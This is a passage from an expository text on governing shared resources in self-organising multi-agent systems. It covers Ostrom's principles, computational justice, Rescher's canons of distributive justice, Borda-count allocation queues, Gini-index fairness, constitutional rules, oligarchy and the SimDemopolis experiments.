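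Other patterns depended on the resource. Clear rules about who belongs mattered most for mobile resources such as fish, which are hard to watch, while monitoring mattered more for forests and canals. Rules that suit local conditions and a balance between what members contribute and what they take mattered for every type of resource. Baggio and colleagues suggest treating the principles as necessary conditions whose importance depends on the kind of system. Pitt and colleagues made a similarly qualified claim when they evaluated their simulation.

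### Scale, history and inequality

Some critics say the list is incomplete. Harkes, who studied fisheries in Indonesia, held that trust, legitimacy and transparency are what keep an institution alive. Other researchers emphasise outside markets, and one study of coral reefs in Papua New Guinea found signs of heavier overfishing near markets. Cox and colleagues accept this criticism but reply that other causes of success don't cancel the evidence for the principles. A scoping review, *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, also supports the principles and adds wealth, conflict between classes and communication among users as factors.

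*Governance by Design* (2026) extends the objection to societies of software agents. It compares Ostrom's principles with a list of social functions derived from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. The principles cover enforcement and collective decisions well, but they don't specify how a society certifies what its members can do or maintains the shared values that Ostrom's villagers could take for granted. This argument rests on comparison with a list, and the simulated institutions lasted without any shared values. However, the simulations assumed that cheats could become more compliant after a suspension, which partly substituted for the shared values of a village.

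It is also uncertain whether principles from villages apply to much larger systems. Zhou and Ianchenko (2026), in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, looked for the principles in the international trade in electronic waste and in the community that maintains Linux, the open-source operating system. Both groups want to reduce a shared burden, discarded hardware in the first case and faulty code in the second. They report that Ostrom's principles tend to appear where such governance succeeds, and they emphasise clear boundaries and layers of organisation. But two cases can't establish how often systems with the same features fail, and layers had one of the weakest links with success in the review of 77 cases. Linux also doesn't always use graduated sanctions. When researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted faulty code, its leaders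 banned everyone with an email address from that university.

A list of conditions also leaves out how a community came to meet them. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from regulatory failure*, studied inexperienced groups on the theory that they need to see an enforcement system fail, and to have guidance in restorative justice, before they can design a wiser one. The agents in the 2012 simulation had no such history. Their penalties and the frequency of checks stayed fixed throughout a run, so a group that was being destroyed by its own monitoring couldn't learn to check less often.

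The most serious objection concerns inequality. Lists of principles tend to treat a community as a single body with common interests, but powerful members can take over a procedure that looks participatory. In the Tanzanian village of Endabeg, residents belonged to the assembly that was supposed to make decisions about grazing land, but the assembly was ineffective and management failed. A researcher who records only whether villagers *can* take part would count this as participation. Cox and colleagues reply that critics who raise this objection don't expect genuine participation to do harm. That is fair, but the test then has to measure who actually influences the rules.

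Ostrom's second principle leaves room for inequality. In the Taos Valley of New Mexico, irrigation communities normally share water in proportion to the land each member owns, which also determines how much work each owes. When water is scarce, they change the rule so that everyone has enough to survive. The 2012 simulation couldn't test a rule like this, because its members all had the same average demand and none was richer than another. Its efficiency measure also wouldn't show the benefit of such a rule, because total use is the same whether a hundred members share the water or ten take it all.

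## Computational justice: fair shares and fair procedures

A reservoir could last for centuries even if fifty households got all the water they asked for and fifty others got none. That allocation would also have done well in the 2012 simulation, which measured survival and total use. But members who get nothing have little reason to keep contributing, and in an open network they can leave.

Pitt, Busquets and Riveret (2013), in *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems*, therefore judge an institution by more than whether it survives. They also ask whether its shares are fair, whether its procedures justify the resources they use, whether its officers are accountable and whether its penalties are proportionate. They use the term "computational justice" for the attempt to write the answers as rules and measures that a system can run.

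### Five kinds of justice

They distinguish five kinds and connect each to a difficulty of open networks and to one or more of Ostrom's principles.

| Kind of justice | What it concerns | The difficulty | Ostrom's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Members' right to take part in decisions that affect them | Nobody outside the group decides for it | 1 and 3 |
| Distributive | Fair shares | There is never enough for everyone at once | 2 |
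| Retributive | Offences, penalties and appeals | Agents break rules, by accident or on purpose | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Procedural | Whether the rules do their job openly and at an acceptable cost | Running the rules uses up the pool | 2 (the fit with local conditions) |
| Interactional | How officers treat members and explain decisions | Agents can't see all the relevant information | 3 (the preferences members bring to a vote) |

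Principle 3 applies more widely than the table shows, because members should also help choose the rules for shares and penalties. Procedural and interactional justice are mainly ways of judging how well the other three kinds of justice work.

The names don't always match ordinary usage. The researchers base natural justice on a human rights principle of participation and inclusion. They mention but don't adopt its meaning in English law, hearing both sides and having an impartial judge, which would put it under Principle 6. An institution could therefore satisfy their version of natural justice while its head judged appeals against its own sanctions.

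### Rescher's seven canons

Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, introduce fair shares with the example of flatmates who have just cleaned their kitchen together. One cleaned the cooker, another the fridge and another the floor, and they find a single chocolate biscuit left in the packet. Aristotle advised treating equals equally, and unequals in proportion to their relevant similarities and differences, but the flatmates still have to decide which differences are relevant.

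In 1966, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher collected seven answers that people had given to this question and called them canons of distributive justice. Applied to a shared battery, they might favour different houses:

| Treat people according to | Who has a claim to the electricity | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Every house, in equal shares | One house is empty and another has a patient on a ventilator |
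| Need | The house with the patient | The neighbours may supply all the power |
| Ability, merit or achievement | The house of a brilliant engineer | She may have done nothing for the pool |
| Effort and sacrifice | A house that turned its heating off to help | The effort may have saved very little |
| Productive contribution | The house that supplied the most | It may just have the sunniest roof |
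| Socially useful services | The house whose owner runs the scheme | Others may never have had the chance |
| Supply and demand | A house that can supply power on windless nights | Scarcity doesn't show who will be cold |

Rescher held that each canon is inadequate by itself. He replaced them with a canon of claims, which requires treating people according to their legitimate claims, positive and negative. He also rejected utility, "the greater good of the greater number", as a complete test of fairness, though he kept it as one consideration. A group that follows him must decide which claims are legitimate in its situation, how to take account of several at once, and what to do when they conflict.

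The farmers Ostrom studied had answers to all three questions. Valencia's irrigators normally took turns, which treated them roughly as equals, but they gave priority to need in a severe drought. A rule based on a single canon couldn't have allowed that change.

### From claims to rankings

To put Rescher's theory into a program, the researchers had to measure the claims. They returned to the scarcity game from the study of monitoring, in which agents pool what they have and always need more. They dropped merit, which has no counterpart in the game, and used three measures for equality and one for each remaining canon. Pitt and Mertzani list them as follows:

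| Canon | What the program records for each agent | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Average allotment | Lowest |
| Equality | How often it has received anything | Lowest |
| Equality | Satisfaction | Lowest |
| Need | Average demand | Lowest |
| Contribution | Average amount provided to the pool | Highest |
| Effort | Rounds spent as a member | Most |
| Social utility | Rounds spent as head | Most |
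| Supply and demand | Rounds in which it took exactly its allotment | Most |

Satisfaction is a number between 0 and 1 that each agent updates after every round. It rises if the agent was allotted at least what it demanded and falls otherwise:

```
allotment ≥ demand:   s  becomes  s + α · (1 − s)
allotment < demand:   s  becomes  s − β · s
```

The constants α and β set how quickly an agent's satisfaction changes. If it stays below a threshold for a set number of rounds, the agent leaves permanently.

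The measure of contribution helps with the secret withholding that monitors couldn't detect. If the head ranks agents by what they provide, an agent that keeps power back moves down the queue, and the head doesn't need to prove that it withheld anything. But this ranking disadvantages honest houses with small solar panels, which may give everything they have and still rank below a rich house that keeps half its power.

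The measure of need ranks the agents that ask for least first, so a house with a ventilator that runs day and night would come last. This ranking has a practical purpose, because the program can't observe need and every agent would exaggerate if the largest demands came first. But it rewards modest requests instead of giving priority to agents with greater need.

Three of the measures also count rounds instead of taking an average, which favours long-standing members. A newcomer that obeys every rule has fewer rounds of membership, compliance and service as head than an old member that occasionally cheats. The equality measures may help the newcomer, since it has received little, but how much depends on their weight.

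### An example with three agents

Suppose the pool holds 0.5 units and agents *a*, *b* and *c* each demand 0.5. In this simplified example, the head uses only three rankings of the agents, by equality, need and contribution. It treats each ranking as a ballot and scores it by Borda count, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third.

| Ranking | Order | Points for *a* | Points for *b* | Points for *c* |
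|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | *b*, *c*, *a* | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Need | *a*, *b*, *c* | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution | *b*, *a*, *c* | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | *b*, *a*, *c* | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The head then forms a queue in order of total points and grants each demand in full until the pool is empty. Agent *b* gets the whole 0.5, and the others get nothing.

The weights can change this. An agent's score is the weighted sum of its points:

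```
score  =  w_equality · points  +  w_need · points  +  w_contribution · points
```

If the institution changes only the weights it gives the agents' claims, to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, agent *a* scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.6. Agent *b* scores 2.3 and *c* scores 1.1, so *a* gets the 0.5 units.

Fixed weights can permanently leave an agent with nothing. Suppose all the weights are equal and agent *c* always ranks last on need and contribution. Even when *c* has gone without for so long that it ranks first on equality, it scores only 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points. The other two agents share the remaining 13, so one of them must have at least 7. Agent *c* will never reach the front of the queue unless equality has more than three times the weight of each of the other canons.

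At the end of each round, the agents can adjust the weights by voting. Each agent ranks the canons by how many points they gave it, and tied canons share their points. The vote in this example goes as follows:

| Voter | Points for equality | Points for need | Points for contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| *b* | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| *c* | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 |

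Equality gains weight because its total is above the average of 6, need loses weight because its total is below the average, and contribution keeps its weight. The change helps *c*, whose best canon is equality.

A vote can also go against the member that most needs protection. Suppose four houses use only two canons. Equality ranks them *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, because *d* has received the least, and contribution ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. Contribution places *a*, *b* and *c* one position higher than equality does, and *d* three positions lower. The three outvote *d*, so equality loses weight in the round when *d* depends on it most.

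In this scheme, agents vote for whatever puts them nearest the front, not for what they think is fair. The head could therefore work out every ballot in advance from the rankings it has already made, so the vote adds no information. It combines the agents' interests into weights that the institution could also get from a formula.

The head has institutionalised power to allot the resource to any agent once the rankings are complete, but it is permitted to allot it only to the agent at the front. If the head skips *b* and gives the 0.5 units to *c*, it breaks a rule, but the allotment is still valid.

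### What happened when agents used the queue

The researchers tested the scheme in two sets of experiments, published in 2012 and 2014. They randomly generated populations of compliant and non-compliant agents, varying the number of agents, the share that cheated, and how likely the cheaters were to break the rules on providing or taking resources. Some experiments had a single group, and others let agents choose between groups that shared resources in different ways. The researchers recorded the agents' utility, how long they stayed, and how equally the institution met their demands.

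They compared four methods: the queue with weights that the agents adjusted, the same claims with fixed weights, a ration, and random allocation. According to Pitt and Mertzani's summary, only the queue with adjustable weights kept the system going and benefited the compliant agents. It was also fairer than the ration or the fixed weights, and compliant agents preferred to join groups that used it. When Pitt and colleagues tested different subsets of the claims, only the full set with adjustable weights achieved these results.

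Part of this result follows from how the agents measure satisfaction. An agent that demands 0.5 units and gets 0.4 becomes as dissatisfied as one that gets nothing. Suppose three agents each demand 0.5 units, the pool holds 0.5 in every round, and satisfaction starts at 0.5 and moves by 10% at a time. Rationing gives each agent about 0.17 units per round. No agent gets its full demand, so everyone's satisfaction drops below 0.1 after 16 rounds. If the agents instead take turns receiving the full 0.5, nobody's satisfaction falls below about 0.3.

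Yet the agents are equally well off under both methods by the game's measure of utility. In the earlier example, an agent gains 2 for each unit it needs and gets, and loses 3 for each unit it needs and doesn't get. With these values, and with every agent contributing all it has, each agent's utility over three rounds is −2 under either method. A ration therefore drives agents away because of a rule about how they feel. For a household that has to keep a freezer running, a third of its electricity every day may be better than all of it every third day, or both may be useless.

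The fixed weights probably failed for the same reason that *c* never reached the front. An agent that ranks poorly under unchanging weights becomes dissatisfied and leaves, taking its contribution with it. The satisfaction rule can't explain the failure, since the fixed-weight queue also grants some demands in full. Random allocation has a different weakness, because it gives cheats the same chance as everyone else.

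The comparison shows that weights that change can outperform fixed weights. To isolate the benefit of voting, an experimenter would need agents whose views about fairness the head couldn't calculate on its own.

Ospina and Sánchez apply the approach to networks that form without a central controller. They combine principles of distributive justice with stochastic games, in which each round's choices affect the situation in the next. They argue that the usual allocation methods need complete information about the network and ignore its members' separate interests.

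### How unfair rounds can add up to a fair whole

The researchers measured fairness with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. They divided each agent's total allotment over a run by its total demand, then calculated the index across these ratios. It is 0 if all the ratios are equal and approaches 1 (or 100, on the scale some authors use) as one agent gets everything.

If the three agents take turns to receive the whole pool, the index behaves like this:

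| Round | Who gets the 0.5 units | Index for that round alone | Index for all rounds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | *a* | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | *c* | 0.67 | 0 |

Each round is as unequal as possible for three agents, but after three rounds they have done equally well. The pattern was less regular in the simulated institution, but over 100 rounds, a series of allocations that Pitt and colleagues call "rather unfair" added up to a "very fair" one.

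This result matters because many familiar fairness tests apply to one allocation at a time. Envy-freeness, for example, requires that no agent prefer another's share to its own. The queue fails this test because agents *a* and *c* envy *b* in the first round, while an allocation that gives nobody anything passes. When there isn't enough for everybody, a group that looks only at single rounds may reject an arrangement that would treat everyone well over a year.

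The length of the period is a choice, though, and a long period can hide harm. A house that had no power throughout January and plenty in June may still have a perfect ratio for the year. The game can't capture this harm, because an agent's losses in one round never affect what it can do in the next.

### Does the index settle what is fair?

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) points out that all the main theories of distributive justice hold that people are moral equals, but disagree about what equal treatment this requires. Egalitarians look at the gaps between people. Others ask what people deserve, whether everyone has enough, how the worst off are doing, or whether everyone had the same opportunities. The Gini index represents only the egalitarian view. An institution that met 10% of every member's demand would have an index of 0, the same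 as one that met every demand in full, but someone who cares about whether members have enough would consider only the second a success.

An egalitarian has to decide what should be equal, and the researchers chose the share of each agent's demand that the institution meets. Suppose the pool holds 0.6 units and two houses demand 0.2 and 0.8. The ration meets the first demand in full and gives the second house the other 0.4, half its demand, so the index is 0.17. To bring it to 0, the head would have to cut the first house to 0.12 and raise the second to 0.48, which isn't obviously fairer. This choice of measure partly explains how a method could beat a ration on a test of equality.

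The index also relies on stated demands, whether or not they are true. If the house that needs 0.2 units claims to need 0.8, equal ratios would give both houses 0.3 units, so the house that exaggerated would get more than it needs. The ranking by need discourages such exaggeration, and an institution that used the index as its target would partly undo that effect.

The index also doesn't account for what agents provide. A cheat that contributes nothing and gets 60% of its demand counts the same as an honest agent that gets 60%. If the institution rewards compliance, as the researchers wanted, the index should get worse while the cheats remain. The findings that the method was fairest and that it benefited compliant agents are easiest to reconcile if the cheats became dissatisfied and left. An index covering only the remaining members would then improve as the worst-treated members left.

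If fairness meant only a low index, the head could do without canons and votes and grant the next demand to whichever agent had the lowest ratio so far. According to Rescher's theory, this would ignore legitimate claims, so its defenders can't also treat the index as enough to establish fairness. Pitt and Mertzani suggest basing fairness instead on everyone's agreement about which claims are legitimate and how to adapt them. On that view, the index is useful as a warning that something may be wrong, but the agreement is the main justification.

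### Judging a procedure

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice. In perfect procedural justice, people know what a fair result is independently of the procedure, and the procedure guarantees it. For example, if the person who cuts a cake takes the last slice, the slices will almost certainly be equal. In imperfect procedural justice, people know what the right result is but can't guarantee it, as in a criminal trial. In pure procedural justice, the only test of the result is whether people followed the procedure, as in a fair lottery.

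The experiments use two of these ideas at once. Judging the result by the Gini index, an outside standard, makes the queue an imperfect procedure, while appealing to the members' agreement makes it closer to a pure one. A designer who doesn't choose between the two won't know what to do when members freely vote for weights that produce a high index.

Pitt and colleagues use a more practical test and ask whether a procedure is fit for its purpose. They draw their criteria from writers in law and public health. A fair procedure lets the people it affects participate adequately and has the best available chance of reaching the correct result. Its officers give reasons for their decisions and allow appeals. Its benefits must also justify its costs and the burdens it puts on individuals.

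A program can turn some of this into numbers, since it already records who has which powers. Of five decisions in the 2012 axioms, ordinary members vote on two, choosing the allocation method and choosing the counting method. The head alone makes the other three, which are opening a ballot, appointing the monitor and ruling on an appeal. A simple measure of participation would therefore be two out of five, though it would be crude, because a vote is worth little if the head never opens a ballot.

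Openness is easier to test. If the head publishes the rankings, the weights and the resulting scores, agent *c* can recompute its 4 points and confirm that it came third. If the head publishes only the allotments, *c* has to trust the head. A program could report the share of decisions that a member can check from the record.

Administrative overhead is the easiest to measure, because an electronic institution's administration uses the same units it distributes. The queue of legitimate claims could have a very high overhead, because it requires measuring what every agent provides and takes in every round. In the simulated reservoir, where each check uses 50 units, checking what all 100 members took would use 5,000 units per step, more than the average supply. The method is practical only where measurement uses almost no resources, as it would with a sealed meter at every house, or where the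 head can rank agents from a sample.

Pitt and colleagues admit that they have "barely scratched the surface" of procedural and interactional justice. Their simulation closest to procedural justice is the experiment with elected officers, where agents judged their group's performance before voting on its methods. They consider this a rudimentary form of it, and warn that measures of an organisation's performance are hard to specify, take and interpret.

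### Members' judgement of their own treatment

Interactional justice covers how well officers treat the people under their authority (interpersonal justice) and the explanations they give for their procedures and results (informational justice). An agent whose share is fair by every measure can still have a complaint if nobody will explain to it how the head calculated that share.

In *Interactional Justice for Sustainable Management of Common-Pool Resources*, Pitt and Diaconescu propose a three-step process. Each agent first uses its own measures to assess how the institution has treated it. The agents then combine these assessments into a shared one by exchanging opinions across a social network. If the shared assessment is bad, they change the rules.

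The second step matters because an agent can easily misread its own experience. Suppose *b* has just received the whole pool and rates its treatment at 0.9, while *a* and *c* are waiting for their turns and rate theirs at 0.3. If agents leave when their rating falls below 0.4, *a* and *c* leave just before their turns, and the institution collapses. If the three agents share their ratings and all adopt the average, 0.5, they stay.

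In a 2017 talk at the University of Otago, Pitt reported a simulation in which agents kept their system going when they formed a shared opinion, using a social network and shared values. The same system collapsed when each agent relied only on its own measures. He described the work as still in progress.

Pitt called the successful system "rule quasi-stable". The idea comes partly from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, for whom a quasi-stable system can be disturbed out of one stable arrangement and settle into a new one. Rawls applied a similar idea to societies that reform their institutions when a change in circumstances makes those institutions unjust. An electricity pool would be quasi-stable in this sense if its members noticed that a dry, windless winter had made their sharing rule unfair and settled on another rule without the group breaking up.

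But averaging can also keep a mistreated agent in the same position. If *a* and *b* each rate their treatment at 0.9 and *c*, which never gets anything, rates its own at 0, the average is 0.6. The members collectively judge the institution fair, even though *c* most needs a different one. The designer could use the lowest rating instead, but then any agent could force a change of rules by claiming to be treated badly. The case for calling the simulated system just depends heavily on whether it lasted because its members understood it better or because the satisfied members outweighed the rest.

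Pitt and Diaconescu take the historian Josiah Ober's account of classical Athens as a model for pooling such judgements. Ober attributes much of the city's success to how it handled knowledge. Citizens pooled what they each knew to make decisions, used common knowledge to coordinate their actions, and wrote down what worked as laws that they could later amend. A community energy system would need to do the same with information about who received what.

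In practice, this depends on who owns the data. Pitt and Diaconescu complain that the electricity meters installed across Europe report to a central operator and can't exchange information with the neighbours' meters. A household with such a meter can see its own bill but has no way to find out whether the house next door had better treatment. They treat the data as a second common-pool resource, which members should govern under the same principles as the electricity. (This is a looser use of the term, since one household's reading of the data leaves just as much for the others.)

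### A chance to contribute

A member can get a fair share, have a vote and receive polite explanations but still have nothing useful to do. None of the five kinds of justice covers this problem. Pitt addresses it in *Contributive Justice and Self-Actualizing Systems* (2023), an essay in the magazine Technology and Society. Following the philosopher Michael Sandel, he says contributive justice exists when everyone has the opportunity to contribute meaningfully to decisions and to productive work.

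Distributive and contributive justice suggest different remedies for a rented flat with no solar panels, which will always rank last on contribution. A distributive remedy would be to give more weight to equality or need, so that the flat gets more electricity. A contributive remedy would be to find other ways for its residents to contribute, such as checking meters, helping newcomers or storing power for the neighbours. The program measures socially useful service by the number of rounds an agent has been head, and only one agent can be head at a time. Rotating the office, or counting other kinds of service, would let more members make a claim based on service.

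Pitt divides the opportunity into three parts. Civic education explains why members should share the burdens of governing themselves, civic participation gives them a way to do it, and civic dignity means that others regard them as full participants. To support these, he says, a digital community would need a platform it owns, participatory design methods, and ways to represent its values, show members their contributions, and let them assess their own standing. These are system requirements that cannot yet be run as a procedure like the Borda count.

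Pitt's requirement that an institution represent its values without reducing them to numbers conflicts with the rest of the programme. He fears that constant scoring would bring back a competition for merit in which a few people collect the rewards and look down on everyone else. He gives the example of academic science, where a study by Blair-Loy and Cech found that rewards went to those who asserted their productivity most confidently, who weren't necessarily the most productive. The queue of legitimate claims leaves out merit, but it still scores every member on eight measures in every round and ranks them. This does no harm among software agents, but if the members are households that can see the list, those at the bottom may feel the loss of standing that contributive justice is supposed to prevent.

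Pitt would test for dignity by asking members whether they have it and accepting their answers. This respects their own view of their lives, and no instrument could measure dignity better. But a community could pass the test because its least powerful members had learned to expect very little.

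## Constitutional rules, outside authority and control by office-holders

All five kinds of justice depend on officers who open ballots, keep records and hear complaints. In the 2012 model, members could vote on how the head shared out the resource, but not on who the head was. Ostrom's scheme would leave the choice of head to constitutional-choice rules, which the model lacked. The model also left out larger institutions and any government that might cancel a vote, so it couldn't test her last two principles.

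Pitt and colleagues intended a separate procedure for appointing the head but did not specify its rules. In their simulation, the program also filled the offices of gatekeeper and monitor at the start and kept them filled throughout. None of this caused problems, because the simulated head called a vote at every step and declared the winner. A head whose owner has a stake in the result may behave differently.

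### A head that breaks no rule

Suppose the 24 houses that share a battery currently use the ration. Sixteen of them want to switch to priority, so that houses with medical equipment come first. The head and seven others, including the gatekeeper, want to keep the ration. The gatekeeper can decide whether to exclude a member once their sanction reaches level 2, and every house occasionally overdraws by accident.

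| What happens | Why it breaks no rule |
|---|---|
| The head opens no ballot on the allocation method | No axiom obliges it to open one |
| The head makes an ally the monitor | The monitor only has to be a member |
| The monitor reports overdraws by the sixteen and ignores the rest | It may report an overdraw but doesn't have to |
| The head sanctions everyone the monitor reports | Each sanction matches the recorded number of offences |
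| The head rejects their appeals | No axiom sets a test for upholding one |
| The gatekeeper excludes nine of them after their second sanctions | They have reached the threshold for exclusion |

Fifteen members remain, and only seven of them want the change. The head can open a ballot, count it honestly and declare that the ration has won by eight votes to seven. Every recorded overdraw happened, so a member who checks the record will find nothing wrong with any single entry. The nine former members can apply to rejoin, but the gatekeeper has no duty to admit them.

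The head doesn't even need allies if it controls which questions go to a vote. When the nine members were divided between the queue, the ration and priority, the queue won under plurality although five of them ranked it last, and it lost once they adopted a runoff. A head that prefers the queue could hold a vote on the allocation method every week but never on the counting method. The queue would then keep winning, even though the members voted often.

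In the scheme by Artikis on which the model is based, any participant could propose a change of rules and another could second it. A designer could restore that power with an axiom such as this one:

```
pow(Agent, open_ballot(Agent, Motion, Inst)) = true holdsAt T
    ←  role_of(Agent, member, Inst) = true holdsAt T
    ∧  seconded(Motion, Inst) = true holdsAt T
    ∧  status(Motion, Inst) = closed holdsAt T
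```

The drawback is more voting. Two members who lost a ballot could reopen the question in every round, so the rules would need a waiting period or more seconders. If the head's position came up for a vote on a fixed date, members would not need the head's permission to replace it.

The designer has deeper control over the agenda through deciding which allocation methods exist. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025), in *Self-governing systems*, compare this with early computer programs that confined users to whatever the current mode allowed. A member who can choose only from options that a computer supplies has lost some control over the rules, even if the vote is fair. *Self-governing systems* points to a support system by Mertzani and Pitt in which people and software agents work together to suggest, simulate and refine new arrangements. This could add a sixth allocation method to five supplied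 by the designer. But somebody still has to decide who may make suggestions, and Pitt, Mertzani and Ober warn that this can become another form of gatekeeping.

### A constitution as a limit on the options

Pitt and colleagues proposed modelling a constitution as a set of constraints on the specification space that would determine which combinations of rules are valid and how difficult it is to move between them. For example, a constitution that forbade discretionary exclusion would leave members 10 of their 20 combinations. Such a constitution would also have protected the reformers on the street, because excluding one of them would have required a vote among 24 members, 16 of them reformers.

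A constraint is ineffective if the people it restrains can remove it. *Constitutional Choice*, a set of lecture slides (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024), illustrates this with an Act from an invented Republic of Absurdistan. The Act lets a minister make any regulations he or she thinks appropriate, except ones that raise taxes, apply retrospectively or create certain crimes. But it also lets regulations do anything an Act of Parliament could do, including modify the Act itself. The minister can therefore delete the exceptions and then raise taxes.

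Making some rules permanent closes this loophole, but it also prevents anyone from correcting mistakes in them. Pitt and Mertzani call this the "dilemma of the rules", in which a group needs enough freedom to act together and enough restriction to stop a few members from taking over. A compromise is to make deeper rules harder, but not impossible, to change. *Constitutional Governance in Metric Spaces* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2026) develops such a procedure. It treats the options as points with distances between them, and uses the same framework for everyday decisions, such as electing officers and setting rates, and for constitutional amendments, where it draws on supermajority voting. The 2012 model did not use such distances.

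### Authority from outside

Pitt and colleagues count Principle 7 as satisfied by default, which is only partly true. In the runs without voting, an outside authority chose the allocation method every 50 steps, so members had neither autonomy nor a vote. Some of the gain the researchers credited to Principle 3 could equally be due to Principle 7. But no run included the case their version of Principle 7 is meant to exclude, in which members adopt a rule and an outsider overrules it.

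A programmer could easily add an outsider by giving a non-member the power to declare a new method, but members would find it much harder to keep one out. Their rules can deny the electricity company any power, so that its declarations have no effect, yet the company may still be able to disconnect the street. Because Principle 7 is about what outsiders do, a group can't secure it just by writing rules for itself.

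Most online institutions depend on several outsiders. Frey and colleagues give the example of Twitter, whose platform was managed by engineers employed by a company that was subject to employment law and the rules for publicly traded firms. Outsiders can also gain influence without overruling anybody. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober ask whether an automated component works for the people in a system or for somebody else. If the electricity company supplied the program that acts as head, it could influence every allocation without changing the members' votes.

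Rules made outside a group can also be better than its own. *Internal vs. External*, by Niranjani, Kumar and Phan Xuan, compared constitutions that AI agents wrote through deliberation against constitutions found by an external evolutionary process. Across 180 simulation runs, the evolved rules did significantly better in settings that called for collective action, but neither kind improved trading between pairs of agents. The external process was searching for rules that worked well, whereas an electricity company would also have its own profits to consider.

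### Institutions inside institutions

Principle 8 calls for several layers of organisation. Diaconescu and Pitt, in *Holonic institutions for multi-scale polycentric self-governance*, describe the principle as easy to express but "arguably structural rather than functional". It specifies that small institutions should sit inside larger ones, but not what each should do for the other.

Pitt and Diaconescu use the writer Arthur Koestler's idea of a holarchy, in which every unit pursues its own objectives and controls its own resources but also belongs to a larger unit and follows its commands. For example, in a district made up of streets, a street can fix a broken meter itself without disturbing the rest of the district. The district deals only with problems the streets can't settle alone, which allows the system to grow.

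The two roles can conflict even when both levels are fair by their own standards. Suppose three streets share 360 units, and both the district and the streets divide their units equally.

| Street | Houses | Units per house if the district treats streets equally | Units per house if it treats houses equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 5 | 8.6 |
| B | 12 | 10 | 8.6 |
| C | 6 | 20 | 8.6 |

If each street has one vote in the district, B and C will outvote A and choose the first rule, even though they have 18 houses between them and A has 24. Nobody in A can change this by voting on A's own rules. Pitt and Diaconescu say that one problem they haven't solved is conflict between communities with incompatible ideas of fairness.

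Nesting also makes Principle 7 harder to satisfy, because the district is an outside authority to each street. A street no longer governs itself if the district can overrule all its decisions, but the district must be able to overrule some of them to stop one street from draining the supply. A constitution therefore has to divide decisions between the levels. For example, it could let the district set each street's total and let the street divide it among houses. In *Hierarchical Self-awareness and Authority for Scalable Self-integrating Systems*, Diaconescu, Porter and colleagues treat authority across levels as a design question in its own right.

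Some dependencies between institutions don't fit a hierarchy. Pitt and colleagues mention an institution for distributing food that depends on another institution for water in a drought. Neither contains the other, so no higher level exists to settle a dispute between them unless somebody creates one.

### Michels's iron law of oligarchy

The head on the street prevented change deliberately, but in 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels argued that a few people come to control organisations even when nobody plans it. His main examples were socialist parties, which had democracy as one of their aims. A large membership can't decide everything together, so it appoints officials. They become better informed than the members and more practised at running meetings, and they develop an interest in keeping their posts. Michels concluded that any organisation, however democratic at first, ends up under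 a few leaders who run it for themselves, which he called the iron law of oligarchy.

In *The evolutionary iron law of oligarchy*, Perret applies the idea to the period when people took up farming and lived in larger groups. On this account, leaders first emerge because they speed up decisions and help a growing group coordinate, and only later use their influence for their own benefit. Because the first step benefits everybody, the second is hard to prevent. The same could happen on the street if members gave the head more and more decisions because it was faster than a ballot.

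*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) uses a formal model to show when a group with power will keep it to itself. It studies votes, held under the existing rules, on who should be allowed to vote. A voting rule is self-maintaining if it would survive every such vote. Many rules would not survive. For example, if five rulers divide all the profits of government equally, three of them can vote to drop the other two and take larger shares. Two of the three can then drop the third. The process stops there because neither of the remaining two can outvote the other.

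Under one set of conditions in Gafni's model, the only stable ruling groups are likewise those with one or two members. In what Gafni calls a fully participative economy, only full democracy is stable if the number of voters is odd. If the number is even, the stable group includes all but one voter. This is because a larger odd-numbered group is more likely to reach the right decision. Michels's law therefore does not always hold in this model, which suggests that the street's residents should worry less about who becomes head if the office brings no extra electricity.

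### Demopolis as a simulation

In *Demopolis*, the historian Josiah Ober describes basic democracy, a form of government meant to resist such a takeover. He treats it as separate from liberalism, so it needs no prior agreement about rights or social justice. Its citizens want security, enough welfare, and freedom from tyranny. Ober imagines a community founded by people who don't want a master. Before they make laws about anything else, they agree on rules about participation, legislation and entrenchment, meaning which rules to protect from ordinary votes.

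In *Democracy by Design*, Pitt and Ober (2018) turned this into a simulation called SimDemopolis. Its agents belong to a social network, play rounds of a public good game, and from time to time decide who holds which office and which rules apply. Pitt and Mertzani describe three groups of experiments, one for each of the founding rules.

Ober's rule on participation gives all citizens a duty to share "in one way or another" in making, judging and enforcing the rules. In the program, this means an equal share of the offices, measured with the Gini index, which Pitt also used for allocations. In one set-up, 20 agents exchanged opinions and voted to redistribute the offices. The researchers set the chance that any two agents were connected at 100%, 25% or 15%, so an agent knew all 19 others, about five, or about three. They describe the outcome as quasi-stable.

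Agents could undermine the rule by refusing to take an office, which left the work and the power to a few others, or by refusing to give one up. A procedure for minor claims dealt with these violations. More connections gave agents more opportunities to misbehave, but also made it more likely that others would notice.

Another experiment tested a more serious abuse, in which the agent with the most connections became director, reappointed itself and gave the other offices to its own contacts. Pitt and Mertzani conclude that the participation rule alone could neither prevent nor cure this. The agents outside the director's circle could detect it only if they were connected to each other. This closely resembles the worked case on the street, and it is their most useful result because the participation rule failed.

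The second group of experiments concerns a representative to whom the members delegate power. The representative can obey or violate the rules, and the members can then revoke its authority or leave it in place. The payoffs, with the representative's first, are:

| | Members revoke | Members don't revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Representative violates | 0, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Representative obeys | −3, −3 | 1, 2 |

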